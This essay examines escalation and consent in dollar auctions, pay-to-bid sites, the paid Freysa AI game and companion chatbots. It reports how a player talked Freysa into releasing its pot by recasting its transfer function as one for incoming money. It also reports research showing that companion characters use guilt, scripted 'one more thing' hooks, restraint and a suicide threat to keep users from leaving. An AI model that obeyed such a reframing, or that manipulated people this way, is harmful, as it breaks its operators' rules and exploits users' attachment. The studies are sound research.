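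Balyeat's *A Class Experiment* describes a more ordinary pattern from about 30 class sessions, with four to eight one-dollar bills auctioned in each. Five or six students usually bid on the first dollar, but only two remain by 50 or 60 cents. Those two bid past a dollar, quickly at first and then with longer and longer pauses. Two classes in 2006 paid $8.50 and $11.10 for four one-dollar bills each, and no bill in either class sold for less than $1.00. One undergraduate came second in one auction at $1.00, won the next at $2.15 and came second again at $1.00, losing $3.15 in a few minutes. Students who had lost money said afterwards that they felt they needed to make up for it.

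A second explanation, from psychologists, is that the bidders' aims change. *Too Much Invested to Quit* (Teger, 1980) is best known for the idea that people enter the auction to make money and stay to beat their rival. Participants in later experiments made many comments that fit this idea. One, who knew that the opponent was a computer, wanted "to inflict financial damage to it". If beating a rival is worth a dollar to someone, she may not be making a mistake by paying a dollar for it. But she didn't enter the auction for that, and she may no longer care about it the next day.

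### Bidders who passed a test on the rules

Students in a noisy classroom may have misheard the rules or assumed the teacher was joking. Hafenbrädl and Woike (2018), in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, removed most of these doubts. They seated Swiss students at separate computers in anonymous groups of four and auctioned 10 Swiss francs, then worth about $10.50. Everyone had to answer questions about the rules correctly before bidding. The students bid money they had earned or expected to earn in the same session.

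Bidding still passed 10 francs in six of the seven groups that began with this auction. On average, the winner bid 14.64 francs and the runner-up 13.89, for a total of 28.53 francs. If bidders had followed the equilibrium described above and raised by the smallest permitted amount each time, about one group in eight would have gone that far.

Other students bid for 10 francs in an ordinary auction, in which the runner-up pays nothing, and the average winning bid was 9.46 francs. Two bidders overpaid slightly, but competition and time pressure were not enough to produce large losses. Migheli (2012), in *It is not just escalation*, points out that winners may pay more than €1 for €1 even when the rules make escalation impossible, because of what they expect others to bid. But such expectations can't explain most of a gap this large.

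Hafenbrädl and Woike also tested several ways of preparing people. The table shows what each group paid for its 10 francs, calculated as the sum of its average highest and second-highest bids.

| Bidders | Groups that bid above 10 francs | Average total paid, in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the rules | 6 of 7 | 28.53 |
| The same students, second auction | 1 of 7 | 9.71 |
| Executives who knew the rules | 4 of 7 | 30.28 |
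| The same executives, second auction | 3 of 7 | 14.71 |
| Students who had played an ordinary auction | 5 of 7 | 29.37 |
| Students who had set themselves a limit | 5 of 7 | 58.14 |
| Students who had seen earlier groups' results | 1 of 7 | 13.75 |
| The same students, second auction | 0 of 7 | 5.57 |

Playing once helped a great deal. The students' second auction brought in almost exactly what the prize was worth, as it can under the theory. The executives improved less, and their years of professional experience hadn't protected them the first time.

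*The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) also found that people learn. Sixteen individuals and 16 two-person teams played ten rounds for €1, always against the same opponent. Teams bid less than individuals on average, but by the final rounds individuals did nearly as well, according to the version published in 2019. The paper treats a minimal opening bid with no further bids as the theory's prediction. Since the game has many other equilibria, the evidence that people learned to bid less is more useful than the finding that they departed from the theory.

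Balyeat's students seem to have learned more slowly, perhaps because a class of 22 still has people who haven't lost money yet. In a group of four, once two people learn not to bid, only two possible bidders remain. Some students who sat out the first two auctions joined the third or fourth, which often had the highest prices. An auctioneer with a steady supply of newcomers, such as a pay-to-bid site, can keep making money even if nobody repeats the mistake.

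Setting a limit did not help. Hafenbrädl and Woike asked 28 students to imagine how the auction would go and to choose the most they would bid. The screen displayed this limit throughout and showed a red warning if they exceeded it. All but four chose 10 francs or less, but 11 went over their own limit. One auction reached 111 francs, which explains the very high average in the table. The other groups paid about 31 francs on average, still slightly more than students who had set no limit.

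Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute this to what the economist George Loewenstein calls the hot–cold empathy gap. Calm people underestimate how differently they will behave when excited, hungry or in pain. The explanation fits the results, but the evidence is mostly what people reported feeling afterwards, and the researchers took no physiological measurements. A limit might also do harm by making the auction seem safe enough to enter. Either way, the students predicted their own behaviour poorly. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Woike said that most people "overestimate their power of self-control".

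With only seven groups in each condition, the laboratory results could be misleading, so Hafenbrädl and Woike ran two larger experiments online. Each participant received $1.20 and could bid for 50 cents against a computer player. The computer was modelled on earlier bidders and kept bidding until $1.10. The researchers told participants they were facing a computer.

The first online experiment, with 193 people, tested whether seeing the catch in advance stops people from overbidding. Before the auction, some participants had to imagine that they had bid 48 cents and their opponent had bid 50, then say what they would do next. The exercise did not reduce overbidding. In this group, 55% went on to bid more than 50 cents for the 50-cent prize, compared with 54% of those who had only learned the rules. Of the participants who set a limit, 73% exceeded it.

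The second experiment had 1,001 participants and much less overbidding. The reason isn't clear, but the researchers suggest that people may have been more careful because the bonus made up a larger share of their pay. Among those who had only learned the rules, 26% bid more than 50 cents and the average highest bid was 42 cents. Seeing earlier players' results cut these figures to 18% and 34 cents. Setting a limit didn't lower the average, which was 43 cents, and 61% of those who set one broke it.

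So being told how others had fared changed people's behaviour, but thinking through the structure of the game did not. The larger experiment suggests that the effect of being told is real but smaller than it appeared in the laboratory groups.

### What the first bid agrees to

The blog post on Shubik's game mentions a player who calls the auction unfair and refuses to pay. It suggests that auctioneers might avoid this problem by collecting the money during the bidding. That would settle who holds the money, but not whether the player's complaint is justified. Suppose Ann passed a test on the rules and planned to stop at 50 cents, but now owes $1.45 for nothing.

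The auctioneer will reply that Ann knew the rules, and this counts for a lot. People can consent to losses they don't expect. A skier accepts the risk of a broken leg even though she expects to get home unhurt, and the resort doesn't owe her hospital costs just because the injury surprised her. If consent covered only expected losses, nobody could agree to a gamble. Ann accepted the risk of paying and getting nothing, which is what happened.

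But a skier doesn't decide to fall, whereas Ann made each of the fifteen bids that took her to $1.45. At the start, she assumed that she would control her bidding. She correctly understood that she could never lose more than she chose to bid, but she was wrong about how much she would choose to bid. A comprehension test measures whether people know the rules, not whether they can predict how they will act. Everyone in the Swiss laboratory passed such a test, yet two-fifths of those who set a limit broke it.

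Her mistake affects what she can plausibly have authorized. She could in principle have given a broad authorization, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, to charge her whatever the bidding led to. But almost all the students set limits no higher than the prize's value, which suggests that few people mean this when they start. Like the pay-to-bid site, the auctioneer therefore has to rely on her later bids.

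Those bids raise a problem about consent over time. Before the auction Ann wants to stop at 50 cents, but once the bidding reaches 95 cents she wants to continue. The auctioneer thinks the later decision should count, because adults may change their minds. A bar usually hasn't wronged someone who plans to have one drink and orders a second. A critic thinks the earlier decision should count, because Ann made it calmly and will probably agree with it again tomorrow.

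Regret doesn't settle the matter, because people who lose fair bets also wish they hadn't made them. The online bidders also had different regrets. One wrote "I feel stupid honestly," but another regretted not having bid higher. It seems better to ask what changed between Ann's two decisions. If she had discovered that the dollar bill was a rare one worth $50, her new plan would deserve as much respect as her old one. But the prize is still worth a dollar, and all she has learned about Ben is that he is stubborn, which is a reason to stop. The changes came from the auction itself, which has made stopping cost her 95 cents and, if the psychologists are right, made her badly want to win.

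### Pressure that the bidders accepted

A critic can therefore say that Ann made each bid under pressure that the auction's design created. This is not duress in the ordinary sense, since the auctioneer threatens only to apply a rule that she accepted. Many fair agreements create similar pressure. A tenant who will lose her deposit if she moves out early may stay in a flat she dislikes, and most people would not say she pays rent involuntarily.

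However, the tenant's lease tells her what leaving will cost, and paying next month's rent doesn't normally raise that cost. Ann can try to escape her loss only by bidding again, and if that fails, the loss is larger. The auctioneer also forbids the two bidders from agreeing to stop and share the dollar, which would be the sensible way to end the contest. Balyeat notes, following Shubik, that the auctioneer needs this ban on collusion. Without it, someone could bid 5 cents and promise to go straight to a dollar if anyone else bid.

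The auctioneer can also add to the pressure without saying anything false. Balyeat finds that when bidding slows, a remark such as "it looks like you are going to lose X dollars" usually restarts it. The remark gives the trailing bidder accurate information about her position when she needs it. By most standards it is excellent disclosure, but it makes her spend more. Balyeat attributes this to people becoming more willing to take risks when they think about a loss instead of a possible gain.

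The theory of the game complicates the critic's case. If Ann thinks there is a fair chance that Ben will stop, raising at 95 cents is reasonable. Her judgment may be sound even though she hates her options. The critic then has to object that somebody put her in a bad position for profit, which is much less convincing if she knew what kind of position she was entering.

### An auctioneer who warns the bidders

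Suppose the auctioneer announces before the first bid that in most of his auctions the top two bidders lose money combined. Haupert (1994), in *Sunk Cost and Marginal Cost*, describes doing nearly the opposite, assuring his students in the class before the auction that there is "no catch". If Ann hears the warning and still ends up owing $1.45, both of her complaints look different.

Her complaint that she couldn't predict her own conduct becomes much weaker. She still doesn't know what she will do at 95 cents, but she knows what people in her position usually do, which is probably a better guide than her own plans. The Swiss students who saw earlier groups' results had this kind of information, and they couldn't skip it because they had to answer questions about it. Only one group in seven bid above 10 francs, and the average winner made a profit of 2.89 francs.

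Yet 82% of the warned students bid, close to the 86% who bid without a warning. Some probably believed they would be the exception. There is also a strategic reason to bid, because the more people a warning frightens away, the more attractive a 5-cent bid becomes to Ann. No announcement can remove this incentive while the auctioneer still offers a dollar for 5 cents.

The warning doesn't change what Ann would lose by quitting, so at 95 cents she faces the same choice she would have faced without it. But it can change whether she may fairly object to being in that position. A bidder who enters understanding that most pairs lose seems to have agreed to a contest that is hard to leave, much as a boxer agrees to be hit, especially if she has played before. That agreement doesn't permit the auctioneer to do whatever he likes once the bidding starts. If he goads the trailing bidder or raises the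 minimum step, as Murnighan did, he adds pressure that bidders weren't warned about.

The warning is least adequate for people who believe it but can't act on it. One online participant decided before the auction not to bid, because most earlier players had lost money, but wrote that "once it began it was very hard to not bid". She had already drawn the right conclusion from the relevant facts, so better wording would not obviously have helped her, though a limit that the auctioneer enforced might have.

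In the larger online experiment, hardly any warned bidders stopped between 50 cents and $1.10. They either gave up by about the value of the prize or kept bidding until the computer quit. Hafenbrädl and Woike suggest that the warning may work on people who are willing to accept a loss at some point, but not on those determined to keep bidding to the end, which would mean that it protects the people who would have lost the least without it.

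An auctioneer who warns bidders could also make a profit. In the Swiss laboratory, groups of warned students paid an average total of 13.75 francs for 10 francs. Nearly all of the winners paid less than 10 francs, at the expense of the runners-up, who lost an average of 6.64 francs each.

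## Pay-to-bid auctions and a paid game against an AI

The dollar auction charges only the top two bidders, whereas a pay-to-bid auction charges everyone who bids.

Swoopo, a German site that opened in 2005, became the largest pay-to-bid auction business. American bidders usually paid 75 cents a bid, and each bid extended the countdown and most often raised the price by 15 cents.

Each bid therefore brought in 90 cents, 75 at once and another 15 when the winner paid. For a camera worth $300, the sums look like this:

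| Bids | Fees | Final price | Site collects | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $75.00 | $15.00 | $90.00 | −$210.00 |
| 334 | $250.50 | $50.10 | $300.60 | +$0.60 |
| 600 | $450.00 | $90.00 | $540.00 | +$240.00 |
| 1,000 | $750.00 | $150.00 | $900.00 | +$600.00 |

A bidder pays 75 cents for the chance that nobody will bid after her. If her bid takes the price to $90, winning is worth $210 to her, so the bid pays on average only when that chance is greater than

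0.75 / (300 − 90),

or 1 in 280. If all the bidders judged this correctly, the site would collect about $300 for the camera on average and make no profit.

Her earlier bids don't appear in the calculation, as in the dollar auction, but in the dollar auction they keep a bidder within reach of the lead. In a pay-to-bid auction, someone who has already spent $200 pays the same 75 cents for the same chance of winning as someone who has just arrived.

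### 166,379 auctions on Swoopo

*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, by the economist Ned Augenblick, uses the results of 166,379 Swoopo auctions from 2005 to 2009. He valued the items at Amazon's prices where he could, because Swoopo's "worth up to" prices were usually too high. On average, bidders together paid 51% more than an item was worth, and Swoopo made an estimated $26 million. Swoopo lost money on slightly more than half of the auctions, so anyone who watched a few would have seen real bargains.

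More than 2,000 of the prizes were cash, whose value is hard to dispute. Those auctions brought in an average of 204% of face value.

High revenue alone doesn't prove a sunk-cost effect, since people may enjoy taking risks or winning. But those tastes should inflate bidding from the start, whereas a sunk-cost effect should grow as people spend more. In most of the auctions, bidding began close to the theoretical prediction and then moved further and further from it. Late in a long auction, a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average.

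Long auctions might also have more stubborn bidders, so Augenblick used a second dataset of 13.3 million bids by 129,403 users to compare each person's behavior across auctions. When someone had spent twice as much in an auction, she was about 1.9 percentage points less likely to leave after her next bid. Money she had recently spent in other auctions made almost no difference. People who had spent more before a break of more than ten minutes were also more likely to come back.

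This is better evidence than Staw's study of business students, because people were risking their own money in a game where past spending gave no advantage. But it isn't an experiment. Someone who badly wants a camera one evening will both spend more and be slower to leave, and comparing her with herself on other evenings doesn't remove that problem. In the auctions with one-cent price rises, which had the highest profit margins, people also bid too much from the beginning, before anyone had spent much, and a sunk-cost effect can't explain this early overbidding.

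Goncalves and Fonseca (2016) also found that people were less likely to drop out of a pay-to-bid auction the more bids they had placed in it. Both studies weaken the reply that every bid is a fresh decision at a stated price. The price is the same each time, but bidders seem to give weight to money they can't recover. They could still leave, and often did. On Swoopo, more than 10% of users who had placed only a few bids left after the next one, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had placed hundreds.

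A complete beginner could expect to lose 60 cents of each 75-cent bid. Among people who had placed 30,000 to 60,000 bids, the sunk-cost effect had almost disappeared, and they made a small profit on average. At the standard fee, 30,000 bids cost $22,500. Goncalves and Fonseca found that people learned much more effectively by taking part in several auctions at once than by taking part repeatedly, perhaps because it is easier to see that another camera is available.

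Most users never came near that level of experience. The average user in Augenblick's detailed data placed 103 bids, and at least 95% of users won nothing in the auctions he recorded. Swoopo could have calculated the share of users who won nothing across its whole site and shown it next to the bid button. That might have discouraged some newcomers, since students in the dollar auctions in Switzerland bid less after seeing earlier groups' results.

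### Rivals that bidders could not count

A site can also make large profits from people with no sunk-cost bias at all. Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas (2010), in *Information Asymmetries in Pay-Per-Bid Auctions*, showed what happens when bidders underestimate how many others are taking part. Take an auction in which the winner pays only her bid fees. Let v be the value of the prize, b the fee for a bid, n the number of players and k the number of players that everybody overlooks. Once someone has bid, the site's expected revenue is

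b × (v/b)^((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)).

With a $100 prize, $1 bids and 50 players who all know how many are playing, this comes to $100. If they all think there are 45 players, it rises to $169, and if they think there are 40, it rises to $326. Each player bids more readily because she thinks fewer people could outbid her.

Swoopo showed bidders a list of everyone who had bid in the last 15 minutes. But many people joined near the end, so ten minutes before a typical auction finished, the list contained only about 20% of those who eventually took part. Although the list was accurate, a bidder who relied on it would have badly misjudged her chances.

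She also couldn't see what other people were paying for their bids. Swoopo auctioned packs of bids, and Byers and colleagues estimated that the winners got the packs for less than half the retail price, even counting what they had spent trying to win other packs. People with cheap bids can afford to bid more often. In the model, this produces extra profit only because the other bidders don't know about it. If everyone knew everyone else's fees, expected revenue would fall to the value of the item.

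Another feature, Swoop It Now, let losing bidders put their fees towards buying the item at Swoopo's full retail price. This limits what a person can lose, but it also gives two determined bidders a reason to keep going, each hoping the other will give up first. Byers and colleagues found signs of such contests among 3,026 auctions that banned automatic bidding. About 9% ended with two people trading at least ten bids, and the longest exchange ran to 201 bids. Auctions with two or more aggressive bidders brought in 246% of the retail price, compared with 62% for auctions with none. This comparison exaggerates the effect of aggression because the researchers' measure of aggression rises with the number of bids a person places, and longer auctions have more bids.

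Bidders probably contributed to Swoopo's profits both by misjudging the number of rivals and by chasing sunk costs. A more accurate count of bidders would correct only the first error.

### What became of the sites

Swoopo's parent company filed for bankruptcy in March 2011. Augenblick found that traffic to pay-to-bid sites generally grew between 2008 and 2012, although people blamed the bankruptcy on a shrinking market, as well as on competition and bad management. By 2012 the new leader, QuiBids, ran nearly 17,000 auctions a week and made an estimated $550,000 a week in profit. Anyone could copy such a site in a few hours, but without enough bidders a copy's auctions ended too early and lost money.

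American authorities acted mainly against sites that cheated. Washington State shut down PennyBiddr after accusing it of using fake bidders to prolong auctions. Wavee agreed to close its site after customers in Georgia complained about late deliveries. Neither case required anyone to decide whether a pay-to-bid auction is fair when the site follows its own rules. Critics compared the honest sites to gambling, while their operators said the auctions involved skill.

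### When bidders know the platform may not deliver

A bidder who trusts a dishonest site is mistaken about a fact, and the formal case for accurate beliefs is clearest for this kind of mistake. *The Upside of Unreliability* (Odahara, 2026) models a contest in which people pay to compete for a prize and, besides the risk of being outbid, face some probability that the platform will keep their payments and give the prize to nobody.

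In the first half of the model, two bidders ignore the risk. Both pay the lower of their two bids, as in a simplified pay-to-bid auction. A dishonest platform can set a bidder against an unbeatable rival and collect her whole bid. Odahara proves that this format lets the platform take at least as much from her as any other auction that always sells to the higher bidder, never charges the loser more than the winner, and takes nothing from people who place no value on the prize. The average amount taken equals the prize's average value to a bidder, which is $50 if valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. In an ordinary auction, where losers pay nothing, setting her against an unbeatable rival would earn the platform nothing from her.

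In the second half, everybody knows the risk, and it can leave customers better off. Suppose two fans each value a concert ticket at $300 but can spend only some amount between $0 and $100. A reseller values the ticket at about $117 and has plenty of money. If the fans bid all they have, the reseller can be sure of beating them by bidding $100. When the platform delivers, he pays only the larger of the fans' two budgets, which averages $67, so he gains $50. When it doesn't, he loses his $100. With q as the probability of non-delivery, he stays out once

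(1 − q) × $50 ≤ q × $100,

which happens when q reaches one third. The fans keep bidding because the ticket is worth so much more to them. At that point consumer surplus, the bidders' total benefit after their payments, is about $122. Just below it, with the reseller still bidding, Odahara puts the total at no more than $78. Any further increase in the risk makes the bidders worse off.

The $78 figure assumes that the fans gain nothing while the reseller takes part. Odahara calls this a conservative benchmark and doesn't work out every possible outcome at low risk, so the improvement could be smaller or could disappear. The result also requires that the people who want the prize most have the least money. The two halves differ in more than what people believe. The first has two bidders without budget limits and measures how much a cheating platform can take, while the second has three bidders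 and measures their total benefit.

Within those limits, the model gives a good reason to publish audited delivery rates, which Odahara recommends along with escrow and refund rules. Deposits and non-transferable tickets could keep resellers out without any risk of non-delivery. But the bidders in both halves calculate perfectly from whatever they believe. None of them keeps bidding because of money already spent, so we can't use the model to predict whether a real bidder who knew the risk would stop.

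### Paying to talk to Freysa

In November 2024, a game called Freysa let people pay to argue with an AI model that controlled a pot of money. The model had instructions never to release the money, and anyone who talked it into doing so would win the pot. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later message cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500. The fee for message n was therefore

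$10 × 1.0078^(n − 1),

which doubles about every 89 messages. The pot started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, and received 70% of every fee.

Few paid games have disclosed so much. Players knew the price and that they were dealing with a machine. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could also inspect the model's instructions and the game's source code. Players didn't know the probability that a message would succeed, and the organisers could hardly have known it either.

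After 482 messages from 195 people, one player convinced the model that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, and then offered to donate $100. The model approved the transfer, and the player won $47,316.05. The last message cost $444 or $449, depending on the report. The formula gives about $420. The difference may come from changes in the price of ether, the cryptocurrency players used to pay.

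Card mentions the dollar auction in a footnote to a blog post about the game. The game and the auction have obvious similarities, but their differences matter more to someone deciding whether to continue.

| | Dollar auction | Freysa |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Fixed | Grows with every message |
| Cost of another try | 10 cents, with 5-cent steps | Rises by 0.78% after each message, whoever sends it |
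| What earlier payments are worth | They keep a bidder close to the lead | Nothing, apart from what the player has learned |
| How to win | Outlast a rival | Find a message that works |
| If nobody persuades the AI | Does not apply | The last sender gets an extra share of the pot |

A Freysa player who stops loses the fees she has paid, but she has no lead to give up to a rival. At the start, a $10 message for a $3,000 pot was worth sending if it had more than a 1 in 300 chance of working. By the end the pot had grown, and a $449 message needed a chance of about 1 in 105. Under the formula, the required chance would have levelled off near 1 in 90, because the pot grows almost as fast as the fee. Unlike the two leading bidders in a dollar auction, Freysa players never reach a point after which they can only lose, so a late message could be worth its fee to somebody with a good idea.

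Skill played a part, since the winner used tricks that had worked on other models. But Card thinks the game was more like a slot machine than poker, because chance partly determined who first found a message that worked. All the winnings beyond the initial pot came from other players, many of whom presumably knew the same tricks.

Freysa's consolation share could have made the game much more like a pay-to-bid auction. Starlog, a site that reviews software projects, describes a timer that would have started after 1,500 messages, though the game ended long before that. If an hour then passed without a new message, the last sender would receive 10% of the pot, and the other players would share the rest in proportion to the messages they had sent. By the published formula, the pot would have held about $2.65 million when the timer started. Players could then have paid $4,500 per message for the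 chance to be the last sender and collect about $265,000, and each new message would have restarted the hour.

### Whether Freysa's players escalated

The published totals don't show whether Freysa's rising fee and growing pot led players to keep paying for more attempts. Players sent an average of 2.5 messages each, which could mean that nearly everyone tried two or three times, or that 190 people sent one message each and the other five sent almost 60 each.

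The high fees seem to have frightened some people away. For the second round, the organisers lowered the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* quotes the explanation that "many humans were scared to message Freysa", although this came from the AI character itself, in an email interview that its developers arranged. A lower cap makes each attempt cheaper, but it may bring in more people who would never have paid $400. The second winner received $12,920.08. In the third round, the cap was $200 and players had to make the character say "I love you". The organisers hid the character's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days, so players began with less information than in the first game.

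A researcher testing for escalation would need each player's messages in order, with the fee, the size of the pot and the amount the player had already spent. She could then compare players who faced the same fee and pot but had spent different amounts. This comparison could still mislead, because a player who has failed five times may have learned something useful, and people with better ideas may try more often. A cleaner test would refund some players' fees at random after a failed message. The refund would remove the sunk cost but not what the player had learned, so if refunded players quit sooner, the others probably kept playing because of the money they had spent.

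Freysa's players paid through a blockchain, so researchers may be able to reconstruct much of the spending, but the published accounts of the game contain no such analysis. Later contests don't necessarily provide a substitute. *APort Vault* (2026) reports 4,371 attempts to talk an AI payment agent into breaking its rules, but the prizes were fixed at $500 to $5,000 a level rather than growing as more people tried.

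## Companion apps and the freedom to leave

The argument's fourth premise is that users remain free to stop. A Freysa player can choose not to send another message, and a bidder can close her browser. Leaving a companion app looks just as easy, but the company relies more on that freedom, because a user agrees only once, when she signs up, and the company treats each month she stays as a sign that she still agrees.

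If she could leave easily, her staying would show fairly clearly that she wants to be there, but if leaving is painful, she may be staying to avoid the pain. That alone doesn't make her consent worthless, since leaving a job or a town also hurts, and most people who stay in theirs do so freely. Where the pain comes from matters more. An auctioneer who goads a bidder when she is about to drop out adds pressure to a contest that was already hard to leave, and some companion apps do much the same to users who say goodbye.

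### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg", and found that 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained at least one. More involved users, judged by how many messages they had sent, were more likely to say goodbye.

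The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
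| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going," after grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

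The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics at once. PolyBuzz used these tactics in 59% of its replies to goodbyes, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, or 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none in its 200 replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without them. Including Flourish lowers the overall share to 31%.

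De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had planned these replies or the models had picked them up in training. On Character.AI, users also create the characters, and some users may like possessive ones. That can't explain the replies on Replika, which gives each user a single companion made by the company. A company that stores its users' conversations can find out how its characters respond to a goodbye, whether or not it planned the responses.

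### What the replies do

More than 3,300 American adults took part in three experiments on these tactics. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion, and the researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, and participants could then stop or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

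| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after Jessie said she had one more thing to tell them. They stayed about 80 seconds longer and typed about 15 more words. Part of the increase is built into the tactic, because people had to send another message to find out what she wanted to tell them.

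Participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the missing-out hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after all five tactics, but it didn't keep them in the chat longer, which suggests that they told Jessie off and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra activity. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, as they might to a clingy friend. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

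The finding about enjoyment is easy to overstate. In the third experiment, people rated their enjoyment at about 57 out of 100 with or without the hook, so it didn't make the chat more enjoyable, but they weren't miserable either. People gave their ratings of curiosity and enjoyment from memory, and the two were closely correlated. Wanting to know what someone was about to say is hardly a cognitive bias. The objection to the hook is that Jessie's line came from a script, with no particular message due to follow it.

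The third experiment also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The hook worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it doesn't need an established relationship. But conversations this short are weak evidence of how the hook affects someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

Customers may punish only the clumsy apps, which would weaken an argument companies might make, that the market punishes bad behavior. People who read the restraint or neglect replies were much more likely to say that they would quit, that they would warn others, and that the company deserved to be sued. The missing-out hook did not significantly increase any of these responses, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Competition could therefore drive out the restraint replies and leave the missing-out hook, the most effective tactic,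 in place.

These experiments show that a pleading reply can override a small decision to stop, in people who have no bond with the character. A delay of a minute or two is very different from being unable to leave, and the experiments do not show lasting harm. The participants were paid strangers who said goodbye on instruction, and nobody followed them afterwards to see whether they grew lonelier, spent more or used such apps more often. A Virginia legislative report, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), likewise finds little causal evidence so far linking particular design features to emotional harm across the population.

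### Leaving for good

Deleting a companion is a bigger decision than ending a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI characters, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Six of the relationships had ended.

One woman decided to delete Replika once her exams were over, but said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything." A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid kept going back because the characters' moving faces seemed lifelike. Another woman tried to break up with a jealous Character.AI boyfriend, who replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The character came from a book in which he had a mental illness, so the threat may have fit the role, but it frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. A fourth user described arguments in which her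 AI boyfriend blocked her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker recruited people through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and some had already posted about their relationships, so their experiences may be more dramatic than most. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed script to test five of the most popular companion apps, and some characters resisted when told that the user was about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's made a mildly guilt-inducing remark and walked away. These are single replies, which could differ on another day. Rauh and colleagues also found that four of the five apps gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe, which affects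 users whatever their characters say.

### Time, memories and levels

By the time a user thinks about leaving, she may have spent a year's worth of money and evenings on a character and told it her secrets. Companion apps show her this investment in several ways. According to Rauh and colleagues, Replika, Linky and Paradot track the relationship in levels and give users in-app currency for their first visit each day. Paradot also awards "relationship points." It told one tester that her character was forming memories, then asked her to upgrade to see them.

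Only some of what keeps a user in a companion app is a sunk cost. Suppose she has paid $20 a month for a year, and a rival offers a better app at the same price. The $240 is gone either way, so staying because of it would be the sunk-cost mistake. But her character's memories will improve next month's conversations. If teaching a new character the same things would take her 30 hours, she has a sound reason to count those hours against moving. Economists call this a switching cost. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that it grows as people confide more in one AI, and that rules letting them take their history elsewhere would reduce it. The argument is theoretical, but a company that refuses to let users export their characters' memories makes it harder to leave without exploiting any mistake.

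Levels fall somewhere in between, since a level that unlocks a feature has some future value. A number that would only reset to zero has almost none, so keeping an app mainly to protect that number is the closest case to a pure sunk-cost effect. Rauh and colleagues showed that the apps contain such numbers, but they studied screens rather than users, so they couldn't measure how many people stay because of them.

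Some evidence points the other way. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people described having to retrain a character each time an update changed its personality. Several abandoned their companions, and one gave up on AI relationships. If past effort alone kept people with a companion, these users should have been among the last to leave. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports that some people deliberately limit their emotional investment because they know the company could take the character away. A teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) had copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters.

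Researchers could test for a sunk-cost effect by adapting the experiment by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, in which some people refused to swap a lottery they had earned for a better one. The adapted version could offer long-term users a copy of their character, with all its memories, on a cheaper and better app. Some might refuse because of the time they had already spent. Others might refuse out of attachment, because they thought the copy would be somebody else, just as a dog owner might turn down a clone. The results would not distinguish between the two groups.

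### Attachment

The evidence for attachment is much stronger. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews it under the four signs psychologists use to recognise an attachment: people stay close to the other party, suffer when separated, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it to do other things. De Freitas considers the evidence for the fourth sign tentative. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Asked to imagine losing it, they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a beloved pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than about losing a favourite app or a car, which suggests grief rather than annoyance about a lost purchase.

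A chatbot's design can strengthen users' attachment to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with users. The relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, and a moderate level of relationship-seeking had the largest effect. Because the researchers set the level, the result is unlikely to be due to lonely people choosing warmer chatbots.

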